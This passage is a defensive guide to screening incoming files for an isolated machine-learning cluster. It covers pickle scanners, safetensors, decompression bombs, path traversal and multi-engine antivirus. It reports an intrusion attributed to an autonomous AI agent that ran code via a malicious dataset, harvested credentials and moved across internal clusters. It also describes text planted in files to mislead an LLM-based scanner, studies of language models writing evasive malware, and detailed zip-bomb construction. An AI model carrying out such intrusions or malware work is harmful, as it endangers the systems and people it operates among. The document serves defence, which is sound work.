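Any such scanner first has to find the pickle. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) identified 22 ways in which five common machine-learning libraries can load a pickle, for example from inside nested archives. All four scanners they tested missed 19 of the 22. They also found 133 functions in Python and popular libraries that an attacker could misuse, and the best scanner missed 89% of them. A denylist is unlikely to keep up, because new library versions keep adding functions.

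The scanner also has to read a file exactly as the loader will. JFrog, which sells its own model scanning, reported three flaws in PickleScan in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). In one, PickleScan used a file's extension to decide how to read it, while PyTorch used the contents, so a malicious pickle with the wrong extension made the scan fail but still loaded. In another, PickleScan failed to scan archives with incorrect checksums, which PyTorch accepted. The developer fixed all three in version 0.0.31.

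An import path that fails closed, rejecting any file the scanner can't finish reading, would have stopped both of those attacks, because the scanner had not finished reading the file. The same rule defeats most techniques that crash the scanner. Liu and colleagues found nine of these, and seven worked against all four products. The site also has to treat "no pickle found" as a failure for any file that its users will load as a pickle.

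Qin and colleagues measured both false alarms and misses on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. They also tested their own scanner, DITTO. For each scanner, the last two columns below count only the files it could read.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
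| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

PickleScan's lack of misses is consistent with the 2025 results because the attacks were different, the software was newer, and PickleScan flags many functions merely for being unfamiliar. A site that imported 100 harmless pickles would have to investigate about 29 false alarms. Fickling flagged nearly everything because its default allowlist is so short.

DITTO follows the loading process without executing risky steps, then uses a language model to judge whether the functions are doing anything suspicious. This is useful because harmless and malicious models often import the same function. But the result depends on the language model. DITTO made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with the small model GPT-4.1-nano. An attacker can also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO resisted the one such attempt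 that Qin and colleagues describe, but that is too little evidence to rely on.

A restricted loader is stricter than a scanner because it imports only functions on an allowlist. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that held only pickles and found that 15.4% had at least one model PyTorch's loader would block. Their own loader, PickleBall, has a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and about a fifth of the harmless ones.

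In July 2026, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) presented three new attacks. The most effective evaded scanners 63% of the time and also got past PyTorch's restricted loader. Scanners and restricted loaders are still worth using where people have to handle pickles, but neither justifies letting a pickle from an unknown source into an isolated environment.

### Why safetensors avoids the problem

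Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer format for model weights. Each file begins with an eight-byte number giving the length of a JSON header, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instructions for importing a module or calling a function, so an attacker has none to redirect. Kellas and colleagues note that people consider the format secure after independent audits.

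The simplicity of safetensors also makes full validation easy. An array of 1,000 by 1,000 two-byte numbers must occupy exactly 2,000,000 bytes, and a checker can check the size of every array this way. The format forbids gaps between arrays, so there is no unused space for a second file. Koch and colleagues advise designers of new formats to leave no optional or slack space where someone could hide data. They also recommend a signature at the start of the file. Safetensors doesn't have one, so a checker has to read the header to recognise the format.

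The safetensors format protects only the weights file. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle file beside it, and some repositories also include Python code. A site should therefore apply its allowlist to each file in a repository. The weights may also make the model misbehave, which no format check will detect.

### The malicious dataset at Hugging Face

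Some datasets come with a Python script that downloads, unpacks or rearranges the data. Anyone who loads the dataset with that script runs a program written by a stranger. Configuration files can pose a similar risk if the software that reads them treats part of the text as code.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a malicious dataset had run code on one of the machines that open uploaded datasets and prepare them for users. The company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The intruder gained wider access to the machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It closed the routes the dataset had used, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.

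A fuller timeline on 27 July, which the security company Elastic summarises, describes only one route that ran code, through a template in a configuration file. The other route, through a dataset loader, used HDF5 files to read data from the worker, including secrets. The first disclosure had described both as ways of running code.

Heber (2026), in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself*, explains the first route on behalf of the organisation that maintains HDF5. The format lets a dataset keep its raw data in a separate file. In the uploaded files, the attacker listed files on Hugging Face's own server as the location of that data. When the dataset service opened the uploads, it read those local files and returned their contents to the attacker. HDF5 ran none of the attacker's code and worked as documented.

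Extension checks, signature checks and full structural validation would have passed these files, because they were valid HDF5. Only restricting files to a safe subset of HDF5 that excludes external storage would have blocked them. Heber recommends rejecting external storage unless someone explicitly needs it, and taking the same care with links to other files, virtual datasets and plugins. Inspection software should report such references without opening them. Heber also advises giving the program that reads the files as little access to the file system as possible, which limits the damage if a check misses something.

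The second route used template injection. A template is text with placeholders that software fills in, and some template languages also allow expressions that the software evaluates. The worker evaluated the attacker's text as part of a template, which ran the code. A check for valid text would not have prevented this, so the allowlist for configuration files has to specify which fields may appear and what values they may hold. The same risk applies to language models, because many come with a template for formatting conversations. A careful site can write its own template for each model it admits.

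### A worked allowlist for a training cluster

Suppose an isolated cluster trains language and image models on outside data and sometimes starts from a published model. The site could accept only the file types listed below.

| Material | Rule | Reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text and JSON | Admit if the characters are valid, nesting is shallow and field names are not repeated | The reader only receives values | Text in old or damaged encodings needs conversion first |
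| Parquet tables | Admit with simple column types and no references to other files; check embedded files separately | Large tables stay compact and have a fixed structure | Datasets with custom column types need conversion |
| Images | Admit PNG and JPEG after rebuilding | Two formats cover most needs and limit the number of parsers | Users lose metadata, and other formats need conversion |
| Model weights | Admit safetensors after full validation | The format has no way to call functions | Models published only as pickles need conversion |
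| Model settings | Admit JSON with an approved set of fields; refuse templates | Software may evaluate other text as code | Staff have to write templates for some models |
| HDF5 arrays | Refuse; convert outside to Parquet or safetensors | A file can refer to data outside itself or require plugins | Conversion takes time and can lose links between datasets |
| Pickles | Refuse; convert weights outside to safetensors | Loading can run any function, and scanners miss attacks | Some models contain custom objects that do not convert |
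| Dataset loader code | Refuse; run it outside and import the resulting data | The loader is a program from a stranger | Staff have to repeat the work when the dataset changes |
| Training code and software packages | Send by a separate route for programs | Users need them to run, so a format check cannot make them safe | Review and signature checks delay updates |

Refusing pickles has the most visible drawback. In March 2025, 21% of the popular models that Kellas and colleagues studied existed only in that format. The share is probably lower among new models, but researchers may still need an older, pickle-only model to compare with their own work.

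Converting a pickle file to safetensors usually means loading it, which can run an attacker's code. Staff should therefore convert it on a disposable machine outside the boundary, with no credentials and no network connection. A malicious pickle could take over that machine and write anything to the output, so a second machine has to validate the safetensors file as untrusted input. Staff can run dataset loaders the same way, but many need the internet to download their data. For those, staff can download the data separately or give the disposable machine access only to the addresses it needs.

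## Unpacking archives and stopping decompression bombs

Suppliers often pack a delivery into archives, such as ZIP files, which bundle files together and compress them. Compression changes the bytes, so malware inside an archive no longer matches its signature. An allowlist check on the archive alone doesn't show whether it holds text or Windows programs. The import path therefore unpacks archives before scanning. Unpacking is risky because whoever made the archive controls how much data comes out, how many files there are and what they are named.

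### Three kinds of decompression bomb

Compression saves space by replacing repeated data with shorter instructions, such as one to repeat a zero a million times. ZIP's most common compression method, DEFLATE, can shrink data by a factor of at most 1,032, so a 42 kB archive compressed once should expand to no more than about 44 MB. Makers of decompression bombs have found several ways to exceed that limit.

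The best-known bomb, 42.zip, contains archives inside archives. Unpacking it once produces only 0.6 MB of further ZIP files, but unpacking all six layers would produce 4.5 petabytes (PB). Other archives unpack to copies of themselves, such as a 440-byte one by the programmer Russ Cox, so a program that opens every archive it finds never finishes.

A limit on nesting depth stops both kinds. But in 2019, David Fifield's *A better zip bomb* showed how to build a bomb that expands fully in a single round of unpacking. The table compares three of Fifield's archives with the older designs.

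| Archive | Packed size | Unpacked once | Every layer unpacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.zip | 42,374 bytes | 558,432 bytes | 4.5 PB |
| Cox's self-containing archive | 440 bytes | 440 bytes | Never ends |
| Fifield's small bomb | 42,374 bytes | 5.46 GB | 5.46 GB |
| Fifield's medium bomb | 9.9 MB | 281 TB | 281 TB |
| Fifield's large bomb | 45.9 MB | 4.5 PB | 4.5 PB |

Fifield's method exploits the directory at the end of a ZIP archive, where each file's entry points to the start of its data. Entries normally point to different data, but Fifield made many of them share one block of highly compressed data, called the kernel. If a 1,000-byte kernel expands to 1 MB, the first file adds 1,078 bytes to the archive, including its headers, but each further 1 MB file adds only 47.

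Some programs rejected this simple version because a ZIP archive repeats each file's name in a second header just before the data, and a single header could not match all the names. Fifield therefore gave every file its own header and placed the headers in a row before the kernel. An unpacker reading the first file then reaches the second file's header where compressed data should be. DEFLATE can store some data uncompressed, so a five-byte marker before each header makes the unpacker copy that header into the output and continue. Each file unpacks to a few useless headers followed by the whole expanded kernel.

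The small bomb spends half its bytes on the kernel and half on headers. Its 21,179-byte kernel expands to 21.8 MB, and 250 files share it, which gives 5.46 GB. Doubling the archive's size allows twice the kernel and twice the files, so the output quadruples. Each file needs 81 bytes of headers and marker, ignoring its name, so an archive of X bytes expands to roughly:

1,032 × X² ÷ (4 × 81) ≈ 3.2 × X² bytes

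For the small bomb this gives 5.7 GB, slightly too much because the formula leaves out the file names.

A depth limit can't stop this design because all the expansion happens in the first layer, which any limit must allow if ZIP files are to be opened at all. An unpacker can look for files that share data, which Fifield considers easy. The check has to be part of the unpacker itself because different ZIP programs can find an archive's directory in different places, and so find different files. A separate program might approve one list of files while the unpacker extracts another. The check also misses bombs that don't share data between files.

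Files that aren't archives can also be decompression bombs. *42.parquet* (Mühleisen, 2024) describes a valid 42 kB Parquet table that would need over 4 PB of memory. Parquet can store a repeated value once, with a count of its repetitions, so a 133-byte file can hold 2 billion numbers. Mühleisen repeated the block containing those numbers 1,000 times, then made 290 sections of the table point to the same 1,000 blocks, much as Fifield's files share a kernel. The resulting table holds 622 trillion numbers, and a program reading a billion per second would take about a week to read them all.

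### A budget for unpacking

Fifield points out that the sizes an archive declares may not match what comes out, so an unpacker has to count the data as it writes it. Some software still doesn't limit how much it extracts. A security advisory from GitHub (2026) reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, unpacked archives without strict limits during installation and updates, so a bomb could use up its processor time, memory or disk. The fix added limits on the number of files and the bytes extracted.

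An import path could unpack an archive as follows:

1. Before opening the archive, set limits on total output, expansion ratio, number of files, nesting depth and time.
2. Start the unpacker in a sandbox with its own disk quota and memory limit and no network connection.
3. Add each file to the count before creating it, and stop if the count exceeds the limit.
4. Decompress the file in small blocks. Before writing each block, add its size to the total and check the total and the ratio.
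5. If a file turns out to be another archive, add one to the depth and unpack it under the same budget.
6. Have a separate process watch the clock and kill the unpacker when time runs out.
7. If the unpacker reaches any limit, delete its output, log which limit it reached and refuse the whole archive.
8. Otherwise, send the extracted files to the next check and leave the original archive outside.

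The shared budget in step 5 is easy to get wrong. If the limit is 10 GB but the software starts a new count for each inner archive, an archive holding 1,000 inner archives could expand to 10 TB without exceeding the limit.

Step 8 deals with programs that find different files in the same archive. Some ZIP readers start at the beginning of the file and don't consult the directory at the end. Fifield expects that such readers would usually extract only the first file from one of these bombs. If a checker worked that way and the site imported the original archive, someone inside the network could open unchecked files. If people there need an archive, the import path can pack the approved files into a new one.

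### A training shard that expands too much

Harmless training data can also expand a great deal when unpacked, so a high expansion ratio doesn't prove that an archive is a bomb. Large datasets usually come in many pieces, called shards. Suppose a site refuses anything that expands more than tenfold and receives the three shards below, whose sizes are hypothetical.

| Shard | Packed | Unpacked | Ratio | Result with a 10:1 limit |
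|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1 GB | 4 GB | 4:1 | Admitted |
| Server logs with many repeated lines | 1 GB | 25 GB | 25:1 | Refused |
| Sparse table | 200 kB | 800 MB | 4,000:1 | Refused |

The sparse table has a single column of 100 million eight-byte numbers, or 800 MB, and all but 10,000 of them are zero. If each non-zero number and the run of zeros before it take about 20 bytes, the packed table is only 200 kB. The table has by far the highest compression ratio but takes up the least space when unpacked. A 20 GB archive that expands ninefold would pass the ratio check and write 180 GB to the disk.

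A limit on total output works better because the site needs to protect disk space. With a limit of 30 GB per shard, all three shards are accepted. The site can base that limit on the supplier's description of the data and a trial with a few shards, but it also needs enough temporary storage, which is 1.5 TB if 50 unpackers run at once. The limit should also suit the machines inside the network that will open the files, which may have less memory than the one that checked them.

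The ratio is still useful if the site sets a separate limit for each compression method. A ZIP file compressed with DEFLATE can't expand more than 1,032 times in one layer unless its files share data, so a site can refuse any that exceed this ratio with almost no risk of losing good data. This would stop Fifield's small bomb during the third of its 250 files. Other methods need other limits. Fifield measured a maximum ratio of about 1.4 million for bzip2, which ZIP files can also use.

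Parquet tables need a separate check because they expand when a program reads them, after any unpacking has finished. The checker should read a table in batches and count the decoded bytes against the same 30 GB limit.

### Skipping the rest or refusing the file

When a scanner reaches a limit, it can skip the rest of the file and pass it, or report that it couldn't finish. ClamAV, Cisco's free antivirus engine, skips by default. According to its configuration manual, *clamd.conf*, ClamAV scans at most 400 MB of data for each incoming file, 10,000 files within a container and 17 levels of nesting, and spends at most two minutes on a scan. It doesn't scan any single file over 100 MB. The alert for files that exceed the size or depth limits is off by default.

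An attacker can exploit this by placing malware after a lot of filler. Five 90 MB files of zeros compress to less than half a megabyte in total but together exceed the 400 MB limit when unpacked. If ClamAV scans them first, it may never reach a sixth file that contains the malware.

Skipping makes more sense for email, which *Cisco Fixes Antimalware Toolkit* (gHale, 2026) describes as ClamAV's main use. Refusing every large attachment would annoy a company's staff. On an import path, though, passing the file defeats the purpose of the check, so the site should turn the alert on and refuse any file that triggers it. The manual doesn't list the file-count and time limits among the alert's triggers, so the site should test what happens when a file reaches either limit.

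Refusing files that exceed the limits is only practical if the limits fit the data. With the defaults, a 1 GB shard exceeds the file-size limit before ClamAV reads any of it, and a shard of a million small images exceeds the file count. ClamAV can't scan files over 2 GB at any setting, and its manual warns that raising the limits too far may severely damage the system. A site can avoid much of this problem by unpacking shards itself, under its own limits, and giving ClamAV the extracted files, though it would still need to split very large ones.

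### Encrypted archives

By default, ClamAV does not flag encrypted archives, so a site that treats "no malware found" as approval would admit them unexamined.

Suppliers have legitimate reasons to encrypt archives, for example if a dataset contains medical records, so the site needs a policy for them. The simplest is to refuse encrypted archives and ask the supplier for another form of delivery. If the data has to stay encrypted in transit, the supplier can send the password separately, and staff can open the archive in a sandbox, as ANSSI allows at a kiosk. Every other check then applies to the decrypted files, as does the unpacking budget, because encryption can hide a bomb. Fifield notes that a newer version of 42.zip requires a password.

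The import path should pass on the files it decrypted and leave the original archive behind. Different files in one ZIP archive can have different passwords, so a password that opens most of an archive may leave one file unchecked, and that file fails the check. However, decryption leaves confidential data readable on a machine outside the isolated environment. A site that can't accept this could put the decryption machine on a separate closed network used only for checking.

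### File names that escape the target folder

Unpackers that don't check file names are also vulnerable to path traversal, an attack in which an archive places files outside the target folder. An unpacker usually creates a file by joining the target folder's path to the name stored in the archive. If the target folder is "/scan/job17/" and the archive contains a file called "../../etc/cron.d/update", each ".." moves up one folder, so the file ends up in "/etc/cron.d", which holds Linux's scheduled tasks. If the unpacker has permission to write there, the system will run the attacker's commands.

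Checking names for ".." isn't enough, because a name can also begin with "/" and give a full path. Some archive formats can also store links, so the first item can create a link called "data" that points to a system folder, and the second can use that link to write a file into the folder.

Antivirus engines also unpack archives, so they can be vulnerable in the same way. In August 2026, ClamAV (2026) fixed a flaw in its bundled copy of UnRAR, which it uses to open RAR archives. On Windows, a file can have extra named data streams, and UnRAR accepted path separators in the stream names, so a crafted archive could write outside ClamAV's temporary folder. The flaw has had a public identifier since 2025, and the UnRAR project had already fixed its own version, but ClamAV's copy remained vulnerable until the August fix.

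An unwanted write can be serious. In an October advisory, Cisco (2026) reported that a crafted email attachment could make its Secure Email Gateway, which scans mail, write arbitrary files and run commands with full administrator rights. Cisco attributed this to improper handling of attachments and did not say whether path traversal was involved.

An unpacker can avoid most of these problems by never using the archive's names on disk. It can save the files as "000001", "000002" and so on, keep the original names in a separate list, and refuse links. Numbering the files also stops one from overwriting another with the same name, and prevents the file-name trick that Desclaux and Syoën used to take over a commercial kiosk. After the checks, the import path can restore names that contain only permitted characters. It should also run the unpacker under an account that can write only to its temporary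 folder, in case a harmful name gets through.

### When the limits themselves fail

When Fifield's bombs first appeared, Böck (2019) reported in *clamav*, a message to a security mailing list, that the sample files caused extremely long ClamAV scans and heavy processor use. Interrupting a scan didn't stop the work if ClamAV was running as a background service.

In 2026 ClamAV fixed several flaws that let files bypass its limits or keep a scan running. It fixed separate memory errors in the same releases.

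| Fixed | File type | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| July | InstallShield (Windows installers) | Extraction could write far more temporary data than the limit allowed |
| July | ALZ archives | Errors in handling sizes could skip the limits |
| August | XAR archives | Unpacking the table of contents could exceed the limits |
| November | XAR archives | Extraction wrote files before enforcing the file-count and size limits |
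| November | CHM (Windows help files) | A directory that looped back on itself kept the scan running forever |
| November | InstallShield | A malformed file table could keep a scan busy indefinitely |
| November | OLE2 (older Office documents) | Crafted directories could use excessive processor time, and deep nesting could exhaust the program's memory stack |

The July InstallShield flaw affected versions as far back as 2009. According to Cisco, it could terminate the scan and temporarily use up system resources, and the only remedy was to install the update. Cisco rated it high severity on Windows, where its own product runs ClamAV with more privileges, and medium on Linux and Mac. Cisco knew of no malicious use when it published the advisory.

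On 4 December gHale reported a Cisco advisory about bypassing ClamAV's configured file and scan time limits, but ClamAV had already released fixes for these flaws on 18 November. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans les produits Cisco* (2026), a notice from the French government's computer emergency team, dates the advisory to the same day. The identifiers in gHale's report, including those for the CHM and InstallShield loops, also match the November release. A site that had installed that release in November was already protected. An offline kiosk that receives new signatures every week but rarely updates the engine could still have all of these flaws, because signatures don't repair the code that reads files.

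The flaws arise because ClamAV has separate code for each file type, and that code has to apply the limits correctly every time it writes a file or follows a pointer. It is easy to miss one place, as happened with XAR files. The August update corrected the handling of the table of contents, but extraction could still exceed the limits until the November fix.

A site can guard against the next such mistake by enforcing a second set of limits outside the scanner. The operating system can give the scanner a fixed amount of disk space and memory, which even a faulty parser can't exceed. A separate process can kill the scanner if it runs too long, but it has to kill the background service itself, as Böck's experience shows. The import path must then treat the file as unchecked.

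The allowlist also helps if it is applied before the scan. A training cluster doesn't need InstallShield, ALZ, XAR or CHM files, so it can refuse them before ClamAV opens them. A kiosk that first scans everything on a USB stick lacks this protection, and one CHM help file that sends the scanner into a loop could keep the kiosk busy until someone restarts it.

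## Scanning with several antivirus engines

After the import path unpacks a delivery and rejects disallowed file types, it scans the remaining files with several antivirus engines. The engines come from different companies, so one may recognise malware that another misses. The benefit depends mostly on how often all the engines miss the same malicious file.

### How an engine reaches a verdict

The quickest method is to compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact bytes, and look it up in a list of known malware. A match is almost never wrong. But changing a single byte gives the file a different hash, so attackers can easily avoid a match.

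A byte signature describes a fragment of the malware, so it still matches when the rest of the file changes. Analysts often write signatures as YARA rules, which combine several patterns with conditions. A rule might flag any Windows program under 1 MB that contains two particular phrases and the code of a known encryption routine.

*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) compared how well hashes and signatures detect AI-written malware. The researchers had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write the same data-stealing program many times, in four parts, and in some runs told it to avoid its earlier designs. Each working version cost between $0.41 and $0.73, so an attacker could send 10,000 targets a different file each, with a different hash, for at most $7,300. But the model always connected the four parts in the same way, and one signature for those connections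 detected every version. This result slightly overstates how well signatures work, because the researchers had all the versions available when they looked for a common pattern. A program written in one piece might also lack such a pattern.

Heuristics are rules that add up suspicious traits, such as a document that opens a command line or a program whose code is mostly encrypted. A learned classifier also weighs traits, but it learns the traits and their weights from large collections of harmless and malicious files. Both can flag malware that nobody has seen before. They can also flag harmless files that look odd, and tuning them to avoid this makes them miss more malware. *LLMalMorph* (2025), a study of malware rewritten by a language model, tested three research classifiers set to flag one harmless file in 1,000. Two missed all ten original malicious programs, and the third caught four.

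An engine can also run the file and watch what it does. An emulator usually runs the file for a few seconds in a software imitation of a computer, while a sandbox is a complete isolated machine that can run it for longer. Both can expose code that the malware keeps encrypted until it starts. However, malware can stay inactive if it detects a sandbox, or wait until someone scrolls down the page. Malware aimed at one isolated network could look for a computer name that exists only there and do nothing anywhere else.

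| Method | What it looks for | Can it detect a zero-day? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | An exact copy of known malware | No |
| Byte signature or YARA rule | Fragments of known malware | Not the new exploit, but perhaps familiar malware that the exploit installs |
| Heuristics | Suspicious traits | Sometimes, if the file has enough of them |
| Learned classifier | Resemblance to past malware | Sometimes, if the attack resembles what it learned from |
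| Emulator or sandbox | Harmful behaviour | Sometimes, if the attack works there and doesn't hide |

Most new malware is an ordinary program that only needs a person to run it and does not depend on a zero-day, a flaw nobody has reported. An engine's score on new malware is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a file, such as an image, that exploits a zero-day.

### What more engines can and can't add

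The argument for buying several antivirus engines is that one may catch malware that another misses. If each of four engines misses 40% of new malware, and their misses are independent, all four will miss 2.6% of it (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

Suppose that 30% of the malware is undetectable by all four engines, perhaps because it uses a technique that no vendor has studied. Each engine still misses 40% overall, which is that 30% plus another 10% of its own. Each engine misses one in seven of the detectable files, so all four miss only about 0.04% of them. Together the engines miss 30.03% of the malware, and more engines of the same kind can reduce only the 0.03%.

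Adding engines also increases false alarms. If each engine flags one harmless file in 10,000 and the engines err independently, the chance that at least one of twenty engines flags a harmless file is 1 − 0.9999²⁰, or about 0.2%. In a delivery of 100,000 harmless files, about 200 would be flagged. If the delivery also held ten malicious files and the engines caught them all, about 95% of the alarms would still be false. Each engine also needs a licence and processing time, and adds another parser that attackers can target.

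### Engines that miss the same files

Some antivirus products share an engine. *Malware Protection Test* (2026), by the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, covered 20 consumer products in March 2026, and ten of them used the Bitdefender, Avira or Avast engine. Avast, AVG and Norton had identical scores throughout. F-Secure, Fortect, TotalAV and G Data had the four highest offline detection rates. A site that bought all four would have three products with the Avira engine and one with Bitdefender's.

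Engines from separate companies can also agree suspiciously often. VirusTotal is an online service that scans each uploaded file with more than 70 engines. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, had it rescan 14,423 Windows programs every day for more than a year, starting in August 2018. They found five groups of engines with nearly identical verdicts. In the largest group, of six engines, each pair gave almost the same history of verdicts for an average of 98% of the files. Another group contained the engines of Microsoft, McAfee and Cyren, which were separate companies.

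Some engines also tended to change a verdict soon after others did. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes this as evidence that vendors widely copy each other's verdicts. Zhu and colleagues are more cautious because two vendors may react to the same outside blacklist at different speeds. In either case, the later verdict adds little information.

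Different engines' false alarms aren't independent either. Zhu and colleagues scanned 80 harmless programs after scrambling their code, as some legitimate companies do to prevent copying. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least one of the programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines raised almost no alarms on 156 harmless programs with ordinary code. A site's false alarm rate could therefore be far above the 0.2% estimate if it imports commercial software with scrambled code, and may be below it if it imports ordinary programs.

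### What OPSWAT's 99.2% measures

OPSWAT's *MetaDefender Kiosk* page advertises "99.2% detection" with the company's largest package of engines. The company's *Package Efficacy Report* describes the test that produced this number and gives results for the smaller packages. The last column of the table below shows what the larger packages would detect if the engines missed files independently of each other and the added engines were as good as the first four.

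| Engines in package | Detected | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.3% | 87.3% (starting point) |
| 8 | 89.9% | 98.4% |
| 12 | 92.3% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 95.1% | 99.97% |
| 20 | 96.4% | More than 99.99% |
| Largest package | 99.2% | – |

Doubling the number of engines from four to eight cut the misses only from 12.7% to 10.1%. Independent engines would have cut them to 1.6%. The added engines may be worse than the first four, but most of the gap is more likely due to the engines missing the same malware.

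The test used the 10,000 threats that people had searched for most often in OPSWAT's online service over the previous 30 days. A file could enter the test only if at least three engines had flagged it. OPSWAT sensibly set this rule to keep harmless files out of the sample, but it also meant that malware missed by every engine could not lower the score. The sample held only executable programs, including adware and other unwanted software, and the engines examined the files without running them. The 99.2% is therefore the largest package's detection rate on malware that OPSWAT's full online collection of engines recognises. It is not an estimate of how much new malware a kiosk will stop, and it doesn't apply to documents, images or datasets.

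Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, also found diminishing returns from adding engines. They used VirusTotal's results for 635,000 malware samples to simulate sites that chose their engines at random. Detection rose quickly at first and flattened after three to seven engines.

The choice of engines mattered. For the 20 most common malware families, nine of 87 engines detected more than 95% of samples on average, while the median engine detected 72%. One of those nine would protect a site better than several of the weaker ones. The study had no separate set of harmless files, so it can't show whether the best engines also raised the most false alarms. Its samples came from a public collection of malware sent in by security researchers, so, like OPSWAT's test, it leaves out malware that nobody has noticed.

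### Detection rates on new and disguised malware

In 2019, even an old attack was fairly easy to hide from antivirus scanners. Ehteshamifar, Gross and colleagues (2019), in *Easy to Fool?*, built 1,395 malicious PDFs around two Adobe Reader flaws that had been public for years. They disguised the files with 19 techniques, alone and in combination, and tested them against 41 scanners. Three combinations got past all but two scanners for at least one of the flaws. Each hid the attack code in an image inside the PDF and ran it only after the user scrolled to a certain page. Scanners that examined the file missed the hidden code, and those that opened it in a sandbox were defeated by the wait for scrolling.

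One of the two remaining scanners, the research tool SAFE-PDF, was the only one of the 41 that no evasion technique defeated, but it also flagged about 35% of the harmless PDFs. Twelve of the 34 commercial engines had identical scores against techniques that altered the file's contents, which again suggests that they share engines or verdicts.

The March 2026 results from AV-Comparatives are much better, though they come from a different kind of test. The laboratory used 10,000 recent samples and installed each product's latest updates. With an internet connection, which lets a product consult its vendor's servers, the average product detected 96.8% of the samples by scanning. Offline, the average fell to 91.2%, so the products missed almost three times as many. The range was also much wider offline:

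| Product | Detected offline | Detected online |
|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Microsoft Defender | 89.2% | 98.1% |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% |
| Quick Heal | 70.4% | 88.3% |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% |

A site with an offline kiosk should choose engines by their offline scores. McAfee had one of the best online scores but one of the worse offline ones. For the same reason, AV-Comparatives does not certify products for isolated industrial sites that need a live cloud connection to protect a machine (*Operational Technology (OT) Certification Test 2026*, 2026).

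The March report also gives an average "protection rate" of 99.79%. To measure this, the testers ran every sample that the scans had missed, so that the product could still block harmful behaviour. A kiosk that only scans files lacks this second check. Even the 91.2% figure may be too high for very new malware, because the laboratory stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February, which gave vendors about a month to write signatures.

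### AI-written variants

Language models make it easy to disguise old malware, but the effect varies widely from one program to another. *LLMalMorph* used Codestral-22B, a fairly small model, to rewrite some functions in the source code of ten known malicious programs. For a simple virus called Exeinfector, the share of VirusTotal engines that flagged the program fell from 72% to an average of 41%. For the ransomware Conti, it fell only from 65% to 64%. Many of the variants that fewer engines flagged no longer behaved like the original; for one program, only 31% of these variants still did. Current models are much better at programming, so an attacker today would probably break fewer programs and might evade more engines.

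*SecRL-Prune* (2026) also found that detections on VirusTotal fell substantially after a model rewrote one function in each of three malicious scripts, though some engines still flagged them. The scripts were short, and one function can make up much of a short file.

Malware that a model writes from scratch seems harder to detect. *MalGEN* (2025) generated malicious programs with several small models and sent them to more than 75 engines on VirusTotal. On average, 4% to 7% of the engines flagged a program, depending on the model that wrote it. The median was three to five engines, and some programs evaded every engine.

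Having many engines helps most in this case. Suppose that four of 75 engines recognise a file. A site that picks four engines at random has about a 20% chance of having at least one of those that recognise it, and a site that picks twenty has about a 72% chance. This calculation assumes that the site chooses at random, but not that the engines are independent. A site can do better than random by avoiding duplicate engines.

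VirusTotal results are only a rough guide to what a kiosk would detect, because vendors often supply VirusTotal with a different version of their engine. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 VirusTotal engines with their desktop versions, run offline. On average, an engine's two versions gave different results for more than a quarter of the malicious files, and the VirusTotal version usually detected more. A smaller study that Haq and colleagues cite found the opposite.

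### How many engines must agree

The site has to decide whether to block a file when any engine flags it or only when a minimum number do. The table shows the trade-off for four independent engines that each detect 60% of malware and flag one in 10,000 harmless files.

| Engines that must flag a file | Malware blocked | Harmless files blocked, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 400 |
| 2 | 82.1% | 0.06 |
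| 3 | 47.5% | Almost none |
| 4 | 13.0% | Almost none |

Requiring a second engine to agree nearly eliminates false alarms in this example but lets through seven times as much malware. Real engines are not independent, so false alarms would fall by less. Two products with the same engine will usually agree whether they are right or wrong, and Zhu and colleagues advise treating votes from such engines as redundant. The simplest way is to give each engine one vote, however many products contain it.

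Blocking on any alarm suits programs and small deliveries, where a mistake could do serious harm and staff have time to investigate each alarm. It is also the only rule with much chance of catching malware like *MalGEN*'s, which few engines recognise. Besides causing false alarms, the rule produces unstable verdicts. When Zhu and colleagues counted a file as malicious if any of 65 engines flagged it, 42% of the files changed status at least once during the study. With a threshold of two engines, only 3% did. In *Maat* (2020), at least one engine changed its verdict on about 85% of a collection of Android apps within two weeks in April 2019.

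A threshold suits large deliveries of low-risk files, especially if CDR will rebuild them anyway. Zhu and colleagues found that a threshold between two and 15 of the 65 engines worked well for ordinary programs, but no threshold worked well for scrambled ones. To make 95% of alarms correct for scrambled programs, they had to require at least 45 engines to flag a file, and they then caught only about half the malware. These numbers don't apply directly to a kiosk with five engines, but its threshold should probably be no higher than two.

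A site can also combine the rules by rejecting a file if two unrelated engines flag it and quarantining it if only one does. The file stays in quarantine until someone examines it or a later scan resolves the disagreement between the engines.

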